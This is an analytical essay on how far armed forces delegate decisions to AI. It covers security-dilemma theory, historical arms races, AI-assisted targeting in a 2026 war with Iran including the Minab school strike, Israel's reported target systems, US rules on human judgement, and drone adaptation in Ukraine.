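L depends on how well a state can survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore most disturbances on the Continent because it was an island, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, had to react early. State deaths are now rare and the penalties for falling behind have usually taken decades to arrive, so L is probably modest for most countries, though perhaps not for Taiwan. Officials can disagree sharply about L. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought their country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe would almost certainly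 follow.

### The four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance and on whether outsiders can tell forces meant for defence from forces meant for attack. The offence-defence balance is whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land or to defend your own. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on attack, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race subsides.

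| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and gain by striking first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history fits the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left because its leaders believed that attackers had a large advantage, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. In Jervis's view, Europe would have been doubly stable if those leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

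Delegating combat decisions to AI belongs in the top row, because the same software can direct an invasion or repel one. The column is harder to choose, because it depends on whether AI favours attack or defence. AI that coordinates a surprise strike on an enemy's radars would help an attacker, while AI that quickly finds and hits advancing troops would help a defender. Early judgements about which side a new weapon favours are unreliable. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, some analysts concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had made defence dominant again, but further study did not settle the question.

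### Why outsiders assume the worst

Satellite photographs of a drone base can't show whether an officer has to approve each strike. The same drone can fly with or without that approval, and a commander could remove the requirement in an afternoon. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with promises about powerful AI in general. A rival would have to believe that the systems it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist. Even if a model has been trained to refuse certain orders, anyone who holds its files can cheaply retrain it. Human review is probably even harder to verify, since an inspector who watched officers approve strikes in peacetime wouldn't know whether anyone would wait for their approval in a war.

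Planners who can't observe a rival's practice have little evidence with which to lower q, so they rely on the rival's announcements and their own fears. They also have a career incentive to overestimate the rival, because an official who underestimates an enemy may share the blame for a defeat, while nobody can easily prove that an official who overestimated one wasted money. But secrecy also protects a cautious state, because outsiders who can't see that its officers still make the decisions can't single it out as an easy target.

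Some uses of AI should cause less alarm than others. Jervis describes a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's land. A system that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship comes close to this, because it has to wait for someone to fire. A missile shield over a whole country is more threatening if the rival relies on nuclear retaliation, because a state that can protect its cities may feel free to attack. Some arms controllers therefore opposed missile defences for cities but accepted them for missile fields. AI that schedules supplies is less threatening than AI that picks targets, because it can't fire at anyone. But an invading army also needs supplies, and governments have long treated railways and ports near a border as a warning when the facilities had no commercial use.

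### The dreadnought races

Germany began building a large battle fleet under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this argument half correct, because the British often forgot that their own navy could seize Germany's trade and colonies. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a fast battleship armed entirely with big guns. It made older battleships much less useful, and Germany soon built similar ships.

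Three years later, British ministers feared that Germany was secretly building faster and might have seventeen such ships by the spring of 1912. Britain ordered eight in a single year, twice as many as some ministers had wanted. Germany had nine by that spring. Defence ministries may misjudge a rival's software by much more than the Admiralty misjudged Germany's fleet, because software is harder to observe than battleships.

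Britain's annual naval budget rose from about £31 million in 1906 to over £50 million in 1914. By 1913 Germany was giving priority to its army and had in effect stopped trying to catch up, but war still followed. Countries that stayed out of the race did not suffer for it in any obvious way. The Netherlands planned dreadnoughts but never built any, and it stayed neutral throughout the First World War. France started building dreadnoughts late and relied on Britain to guard the Channel. Germany did invade France in 1914, but by land, where more battleships would not have helped.

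Argentina and Chile ended a naval race in 1902 with treaties that included a five-year halt to naval purchases. Then Brazil ordered two dreadnoughts in 1907. *Percepción de amenazas y estrategias de equilibrio* (Ventura De Marco, 2023) traces Argentina's response through naval and diplomatic archives. A naval commission warned that fighting the new Brazilian fleet would be a "useless sacrifice". In 1908 Argentina's congress approved two dreadnoughts and eighteen destroyers. The law set aside about 54 million gold pesos, then worth nearly as many US dollars, and the government had to borrow part of the money.

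Argentina also tried diplomacy. Its foreign minister, Estanislao Zeballos, suggested that Brazil hand over one of its new battleships. The next minister proposed naval parity with American help, and Brazil at first accepted but later refused. Argentine agents also obtained plans of the guns on later Brazilian and Chilean ships, in time for Argentina to adjust its own. Such spying can make an arms race more stable by replacing guesses with facts, but stolen plans would not show how an army uses its AI.

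The First World War ended the race by cutting off European money and shipyards. Ventura De Marco considers Argentina's strategy successful because it restored the balance with Brazil. But Argentina had gone about four years without a dreadnought while Brazil had two, and Brazil did not attack. Uruguay lies between the two rivals and never bought a dreadnought, and no one attacked it either. So the ships may have reassured Argentina more than they protected it, though Argentine officials could not have known this in 1908.

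### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States feared that it was losing a missile race with the Soviet Union, though it was actually ahead. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. One American intelligence estimate allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four.

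The correction came too late to prevent the American build-up. Kennedy added about $6 billion to the defence budget in 1961, partly for missiles, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. The Soviet Union then built up its own forces, and the two countries did not agree to limit their missile launchers until 1972.

The Soviet Union itself stayed out of the race at first. Nobody attacked it while it had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but it felt exposed, and many historians count that among its reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength had made its position worse by provoking an American build-up that it could not yet match. A government that exaggerates how much it has delegated to AI could provoke its rivals in the same way.

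### Rivalry as an official justification

American officials in 2026 regularly gave rivalry as a reason to move quickly. In its January memorandum, the Department of War called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and told staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. It set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and it wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Defense chief Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

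The memorandum's main text names no rival, gives no estimate of what any rival has done, and doesn't discuss whether both sides might hold back. Jervis found the same omission in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

President Trump has used rivalry with China as an argument against civilian AI regulation. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on testing AI models, saying that it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Two weeks later he signed a weaker version, in which voluntary government testing would start 30 days before a model's release instead of 90 (Sheehan, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). In September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com,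 *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). His position had softened by November, when he accepted guardrails in an interview on condition that they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" to China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). He also claimed that China does not restrict AI in this way.

The claim about China is false. Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations in China, including one that requires public models to give approved answers to at least 90 per cent of sensitive test questions. These rules initially delayed some Chinese products by months, yet China largely caught up with the United States while the rules were in force. Sheehan doesn't credit the rules for this, and American companies have since regained some of their lead because they have more money and computing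 power. But China's record is good evidence that heavy regulation need not make a country lose the race.

An official who really fears a rival should respond to evidence about that rival and make some sacrifices to stay ahead. Someone who uses the rival as a convenient argument will mostly raise it against rules they already disliked. Trump had long preferred to let technology companies police themselves. In May he said that Nvidia's H200 chips had come up at the Beijing summit, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Selling advanced chips to China is an odd policy for someone who thinks the race decides everything. But *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" while the two governments discussed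 guardrails. People can believe an argument and also find it useful, so motives are probably mixed.

Trump's November condition is also much weaker than a claim that rivalry leaves no choice. It allows any safeguard that doesn't put the country far behind, which might well include a short delay for human approval of military decisions.

### Whether restraint can be signalled

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is persuasive only if a state that meant to break it would lose too much by making it. Money spent in advance does little good, because an aggressive state would willingly spend it to gain time. Penalties work better if they apply only to a state that breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize them if the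 United States attacked. A more speculative option is to build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression.

They admit that any penalty might seem small compared with the gains from overwhelming power, and that a later government might not share the current one's intentions. They still think several measures together might reassure a rival that already doubts the United States could or would dominate it.

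A promise to keep human review should be easier to make credible in one respect. Breaking it would gain a state less than world dominance, so the risk to its reputation might be enough to deter cheating. But a state's reputation suffers only if it is caught, and removing an approval step is very hard to detect. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006), whose cases include the Anglo-German race, is more pessimistic about reassurance in general. It argues that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only when attack and defence look different and neither has the advantage. Delegation does not meet the first condition, because delegating for defence looks the same as delegating for attack.

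Governments would probably do better to limit things they can count, such as armed drones near a border. Jervis recommends splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can check the last step before taking the next and loses little if the other cheats. Distrust makes even the first step difficult. In Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), the analyst Hart says that China used earlier safety talks mainly to gather information, often sending diplomats without technical knowledge. If China sent technical experts, Hart would take it as a sign that the talks were serious.

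### Racing for AI without removing officers

States can also race to acquire AI without removing human judgment. The navies that bought dreadnoughts left their captains in command. Kennedy tightened human control over nuclear weapons in Europe while the United States was building up its missile force, ordering locks so that nobody could fire the weapons without authorisation.

The Department of War could follow that example, since its memorandum calls for AI "decision support" and doesn't order commanders to stop making decisions. However, the memorandum requires officials to measure how fast units adopt AI but not how carefully officers review its recommendations, so a unit could improve its score by approving recommendations faster.

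## What armed forces and intelligence agencies have handed to AI

By late 2026 armed forces had handed AI much of the work of searching intelligence and listing possible targets. Some also let machines fire without a further order, mostly to defend against missiles. No state had publicly put an AI system in command of a military unit. The argument that delegation brings an advantage therefore depends on the cases in the middle of this table, where the AI's advice can become the decision.

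| Task | The AI's part | The human part | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and intelligence analysis | Detects objects, ranks and summarises reports | Judging what the results mean | Advice, except about what to ignore |
| Target nomination | Suggests and prioritises targets | Approving or rejecting them | Advice that can become the decision |
| Weapon release | Fires at incoming missiles and, in some weapons, at other targets | Switching the system on and setting its limits | Unsupervised within those limits |
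| Planning | Matches units and munitions to targets, drafts plans | Choosing a plan | Advice |
| Command | Gives commanders a shared picture of the battle | Setting aims and priorities | Very little |

### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Armed forces delegated some decisions to fire to machines long before modern AI. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy adopted in 1980, can find, track and shoot at a missile without a further order. Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, has an automatic mode, and so does the army's Patriot air-defence system.

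Ships automate their missile defences because an attack leaves so little time to respond. A radar twenty metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying at five metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 800 metres a second, the missile arrives in 35 seconds, and it crosses the last two kilometres, where the Phalanx gun works, in two and a half. Nobody can make a considered decision in that time, so removing the person clearly gives the ship an advantage.

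These systems have made fatal mistakes. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The crew that fired on the Tornado had accepted the system's classification of it as an incoming missile. But keeping people in the decision doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after misreading data that correctly showed it climbing.

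Navies have used automatic defences for over forty years without replacing their captains, which is some evidence that a state can delegate one urgent task and stop there. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that AI is extending autonomy beyond such narrow settings to cities and ground combat, where civilians are much harder to tell from enemies than a missile is from a ship. Some offensive weapons also pick their own targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. The record of a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, includes an August 2026 *New York Times* report that a drone guided entirely by AI killed three Ukrainians.

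### Maven in the war with Iran

Project Maven began with image recognition, but the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now covers most of the targeting process. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It then finds the unit best placed to strike a target and suggests an angle of attack and munitions. American forces have used it in targeting since at least 2019.

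The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to Congress in May, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven and a related data platform with helping American forces strike about 13,000 targets within weeks. He wrote that the systems had cut targeting from "days into seconds", and that coordinating targeting across the region now took hours instead of weeks. The second figure is probably the better guide to the whole process, because people still have to process suggestions that take seconds to generate.

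American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have processed before Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Accounts differ on how many of these the software proposed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), Claude mostly scanned and summarised documents, while fixed sites such as bases came from lists that people had compiled over decades. If so, AI sped up the handling of targets that analysts had already chosen, which is a much weaker form of delegation.

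### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound, and the American target database still listed it as part of the base. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the database.

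People disagree about AI's part in the Minab school strike. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error. Albergotti's sources argued that AI might have prevented it, since software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school on the internet. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report in which officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, the wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

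Maven probably didn't choose the school, but people may have checked less because they had Maven, which would reconcile these accounts. The Bloomberg investigation reported that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected the software to flag outdated intelligence, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. It later added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

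Commanders also made choices that the software did not require. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for the sake of "expediency". According to Erfan, the Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Minab is therefore good evidence that a campaign can move too fast for its own checks to work, but much weaker evidence that AI made the fatal decision. Witnesses at the September hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported.

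### Israel's target lists

Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza comes closer to real delegation. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked about 37,000 of them. He based his account on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army's own check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

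The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, since the opposing account comes from anonymous officers and the military hasn't opened its records. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says the group has documented several automated tools Israel has used in Gaza, only some of which use AI.

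Another system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. That increase is an improvement only if the extra targets are worth striking.

### Language models in offices and intelligence agencies

Far more American defence personnel use AI for office work than for targeting. By May 2026 the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, GenAI.mil, had over 1.2 million users and 60,000 AI agents, Stanley reported, but the department had trained only about 30,000 people to use it. Some of the agents search legislation, and others give guidance on the law of armed conflict during operations. An officer who asks one of these legal agents whether a strike is lawful and simply follows the answer has delegated a legal judgement, even though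 the agent doesn't control any weapons.

The Pentagon's AI office told a court that a government version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Just Security reports that the declaration came in a lawsuit against xAI, so the department may have had reason to stress the model's importance. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from ranking targets to formatting a document.

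Intelligence agencies have gone further with routine reports. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the United States, said it had begun to issue some standard reports that AI produced with no human involvement. Readers still decide how to act on these reports, but they do so without an analyst having judged whether the contents are true.

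### When approval is still a decision

An officer who approved 500 AI-nominated targets in a ten-hour shift would have an average of 72 seconds for each. An article in Just Security questions whether anyone can exercise independent judgement under such conditions, and doubts that approving a final output without examining the data behind it counts as meaningful control.

A reasonable test of the officer's approval is whether the officer would have stopped a bad nomination. The approval is a formality unless the officer has some information that didn't come through the same system, enough time to use it, and the freedom to refuse without harming their career.

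Counting refusals won't show whether an approval is a formality. Suppose 50 of the 500 nominations are wrong. A careful officer refuses 40 of those 50 and lets 10 through. A careless officer also refuses 40 nominations but picks them nearly at random, so only about 4 of the refusals are right and about 46 mistakes go through. An army could tell the two apart by slipping in nominations it knows are wrong and counting how many each officer catches, as airports do to test baggage screeners.

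Speed alone doesn't prove delegation either. If lawyers and analysts have studied a radar station for months, a commander can approve a strike on it in five seconds and still rely on human judgement. But that judgement goes out of date, as it did at Minab. A commander may also decide about a whole class of targets at once, much as a ship's captain does by switching Phalanx to automatic. This is a real decision about policy if the commander knows the system's error rate and has accepted it for that situation, but the machine still makes the individual choices.

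Delegation is harder to notice in the analyst's case. If a model ranks 10,000 intercepted messages and an analyst reads the top 200, the model's ranking determines that nobody will read the other 9,800, however carefully the analyst considers those 200. Agencies had to leave most material unread before AI too, and tired people missed things. Stanley recalls analysts watching drone video for sixteen hours a day. The ranking may well be an improvement, but it still delegates the choice of what to read.

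Agencies can check the ranking by reading a random sample of the messages the model ranked low. If an analyst reads 100 of these unread messages and finds nothing important, the true share of important ones is probably below 3 per cent (the usual 95 per cent bound is about 3 divided by the sample size). But 3 per cent of the 9,800 unread messages is 294. To lower the bound to 30 messages, the analyst would have to read around 1,000, five times as many as the ranking was meant to leave for analysts to read.

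### What the rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the directive exempts supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack.

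The directive does not require a human to approve every strike, though many people think it does. What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and may mean only that a commander understood the system before turning it on. Defense One (2026) describes Pentagon policy as still requiring humans to select all targets, a description that fits what officials say about the Iran campaign better than it fits the directive's text.

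The directive also covers weapons, whereas Maven produces lists and plans. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed that AI systems used in applying force should make no more errors than trained human operators. Just Security finds that nearly every Senate proposal would require some form of human control, but that none fully defines it.

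Without a law, the rule rests on a directive, which officials can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise without Congress, according to an expert quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026). The board that the Department of War set up in January can presumably waive this directive too. But human control has political support within the administration as well as among its critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling Air Force graduates that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines".

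America's allies Britain and France have similarly flexible policies, which would allow them to delegate a great deal to AI. Britain's 2022 policy rules out weapons that work without "context-appropriate human involvement", and France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows partly autonomous ones.

### Chinese doctrine

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", with AI built into sensing, command and weapons much as computer networks were in the earlier "informatized" stage. Many of them see faster and better command decisions as the main benefit. China may have a stronger motive than the United States to automate command, because its military press has complained for years that many officers can't judge a situation or make operational decisions. The People's Liberation Army hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so those officers have had little chance to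 learn.

China's diplomatic position permits much of this. In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It later defined unacceptable autonomous weapons as those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they start and that can learn beyond what humans expect, so a drone with an off switch would not meet the definition.

China's military doctrine is a poor guide to how much it has delegated to AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024) describes China's military uses of AI as "still shrouded in secrecy". Articles about intelligentized war may describe plans or hopes, or argue for a bigger budget.

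### Measured advantages

Most published statistics on the benefits of military AI come from the people who build, buy or run the systems. The best-known one on staffing is from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of Maven for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match targeting performance that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

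| Measure | Result | Who reported it | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets on the first day in Iran | Over 1,000, about ten times earlier capacity | Press reports | Assisting officers |
| Coordinating targeting in the region | Hours instead of weeks | Stanley | Assisting officers, joining up systems |
| Staff in a targeting cell | About 20 instead of over 2,000 | Probasco, from work with the corps | Removing analysts and clerks |
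| Recognising tanks in early tests | 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for analysts | Pentagon data | None, since people did better |

In snow, the system's score fell to 30 per cent. The accuracy figures are old, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, so they shouldn't count for much against current systems. But the Pentagon hasn't published a newer comparison, so the public has good evidence that AI makes targeting faster and hardly any that it makes targeting more accurate.

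Some of the speed may come from combining systems rather than from AI. In a video quoted by ABC 17 News, Stanley said the work had previously been spread over eight or nine systems. The written statement also describes fixing this workflow as the real breakthrough. An army that put its databases on one screen but left every decision to humans would presumably gain some of the same speed.

The number of targets struck is also a measure of effort, not of success. The United States had far stronger air power than Iran with or without Maven, and its commanders were still launching strikes in July. Relying on AI can also give an enemy new targets. Stanley reports that Iran attacked commercial data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates early in the war, presumably because the American side needed computing power.

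None of these results shows what would happen if a force removed the approving officer, but there is a serious argument that it would gain a lot of speed. If preparing a target takes ten hours and reviewing it takes ten minutes, skipping review saves under 2 per cent of the total time. If AI cuts preparation to one minute, skipping review makes the process eleven times faster. As the software speeds up preparation, human review takes up a larger share of the total time.

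The time saved by removing human review matters most for targets that move or shoot back. For buildings, a force can add reviewers working in parallel. Giving each of 1,000 targets a ten-minute review within a day would take about 14 officers on twelve-hour shifts, and a full hour for each would take about 84. A force the size of the American military can easily spare that many. Removing people therefore gives a real advantage where seconds decide the outcome, as with missiles and perhaps drone swarms, but a very small one for most of what American forces hit in Iran.

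### Support for command and command itself

In comments to Task & Purpose, the retired general David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI that supports the chain of decisions leading to a strike from AI that controls it. Nearly all publicly known uses are for support. Maven drafts options, and commanders choose among them. A tool for Indo-Pacific Command advises on supplies and risk. Stanley's office describes its new drone swarms as "semi-autonomous". The office is also working with European Command on AI agents for "decision-making and process automation", which could move closer to control, though the statement doesn't specify which decisions the agents would make.

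Secrecy makes this record incomplete. Even the leaders of the House's defence committee didn't know how the military was using AI against Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Commanders could come to depend on AI if the same system produces every option they see and they have no staff left to develop others. For example, a targeting cell that has shrunk from 2,000 people to 20 can't go back to its old method in the middle of a war.

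## Weak feedback in peacetime and fast adaptation in war

An army that lets AI choose targets in peacetime may not learn for decades whether this made it stronger. Most countries rarely fight major wars, and each war differs from the last in its enemy, terrain and weapons. If a reform raised an army's chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 per cent, an analyst would need the results of about 190 wars to detect the improvement by the usual statistical standards. At one war every twenty years, collecting those results would take almost 4,000 years.

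Exercises are a poor substitute for combat, partly because the organisers often want to show that a plan works. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American war game that cost about $250 million, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank 16 American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers put the ships back into the game and then restricted what Van Riper could do. Opponents also hide their methods. Many radars and radios have settings that armies save for war, so that rivals cannot record the signals and prepare a jammer. An AI system trained on a rival's peacetime signals could therefore pass its tests and still fail when fighting starts.

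The political scientist Barry Posen argues, in an essay discussed by the Niskanen Center, that armies face more uncertainty than other government agencies and adopt doctrine, their official ideas about how to fight, to reduce it. If so, officers have a reason to keep a doctrine even when nobody knows whether it works.

### What makes armies change without a war

Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) argues that armed forces seldom reform themselves, and that civilian leaders step in when a foreign threat grows. For example, in 1937 the British minister Thomas Inskip made the Royal Air Force put fighters ahead of the bombers it preferred, less than three years before the Battle of Britain.

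Stephen Rosen disagrees in *Winning the Next War* (1991). He thinks civilians usually lack the knowledge and authority to change how a service fights. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, major change requires senior officers to redefine how their service will fight and to open paths to promotion for younger officers who support the new approach. Those younger officers may need twenty years to reach high command, so an army could be slow to change even under a serious threat.

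The historian Williamson Murray puts more weight on honest testing. After 1918 the German army had over 400 officers study the lessons of the war, while the British army did not set up a comparable committee until 1932. If Murray is right, a frightened army that tests its ideas badly may reform in the wrong direction.

The American navy's development of aircraft carriers gives all three some support. Its war college played games with imaginary carriers before the navy had a working one, and the players learned that a carrier's strength depended on launching many aircraft at once. Joseph Reeves, who had studied and taught there, took command of the fleet's aircraft in 1925 and raised the number on the first American carrier from about a dozen to more than forty. Congress helped in 1926 by requiring carrier captains to be qualified aviators, which gave ambitious officers a reason to learn to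 fly. Britain had carriers first and faced a similar threat from Japan, but got quite different results. Its air force controlled naval aircraft for most of the period, and its navy had few senior aviators.

Most scholars of military innovation now think that fear of a rival can create an opportunity for change but can't explain why a particular army took it. That is a problem for the argument from rivalry, which depends on threatened states adopting what works. Armies can also abandon a new idea without trying it in battle. Magula's *The Innovation Gamble* compares eight peacetime innovations and finds that how an organization developed an idea affected whether it kept it. One was Active Defense, a doctrine the US Army adopted in 1976 and replaced six years later, with no major war in between.

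### Adaptation in the First World War

War gives armies much faster feedback, but with terrible loss of life. In the summer of 1915, Germany introduced a fighter whose machine gun fired through the spinning propeller. A mechanical gear timed the shots to miss the blades, which no pilot could have done by hand. The pilot still chose whom to attack. By early 1916, Britain and France had fighters that could beat it. Germany regained the advantage in September 1916 with the Albatros, and in April 1917 Britain lost about 245 aircraft. New British fighters had largely closed the gap by that summer. The advantage changed hands roughly every seven to nine months.

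Armies on the ground took longer to adapt. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme, the British army suffered more than 57,000 casualties after a week of shelling that had warned the Germans of the attack. At Cambrai in November 1917, about 1,000 British guns opened fire without any ranging shots, and infantry followed some 380 tanks up to five miles forward. The British had taken sixteen months to learn a method that worked, but ten days after the attack, German troops used new tactics of their own to retake much of the ground.

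### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Russia's war on Ukraine has produced a similar contest over drones. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces this contest through interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Much of the contest concerns jamming, which drowns out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. One remedy is AI terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone during the last part of its flight. According to Trench Art, short-range drones were the first to get it on a large scale, in 2025, and medium-range drones followed in 2026.

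| When | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Ukrainians spot Russian columns with commercial drones from 8 to 10 km away | Russia brings up jammers on trucks; by autumn, better antennas and batteries extend the drones' range to 10.5 km |
| Early 2023 | Small drones that pilots fly through a camera view begin striking targets | Jammers shrink during the year to devices of 1 to 30 kg |
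| Mid-2023 | Both sides work on drones that recognise and follow a target | Early versions prove unreliable |
| 2024 | Drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio | Jamming can't stop them, so troops rely more on nets, guns and interceptor drones |
| 2025–2026 | AI terminal guidance spreads | Jamming loses more of its value |

Small changes could happen very quickly. *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, cites an account of products going from prototype to the front within weeks. AI guidance took much longer. Ukrainian developers turned to it in 2023 to beat jamming, and Trench Art's *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) reports that they needed more than two years to make it work at scale. The shifts in the air war of 1915 to 1917 came faster, even though the main novelty in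 AI guidance was software.

According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and over 500 companies made 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that by November 2026 Ukraine had allocated about 30 billion euros to buy nine million drones that year. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties at the front in 2022 and over 70 per cent in 2025.

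With so many flights, an army can quickly find out what works. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A single crew could notice that difference in an afternoon. The chance of at least three hits in five flights is about 3 per cent for a drone that hits 15 per cent of the time and about 90 per cent for one that hits 75 per cent of the time.

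The true gain was probably smaller on average. Some of CSIS's interviewees make the drones. An official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* said that manually flown drones hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so the new rate would be roughly double that. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer still called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). In one video from early 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris.

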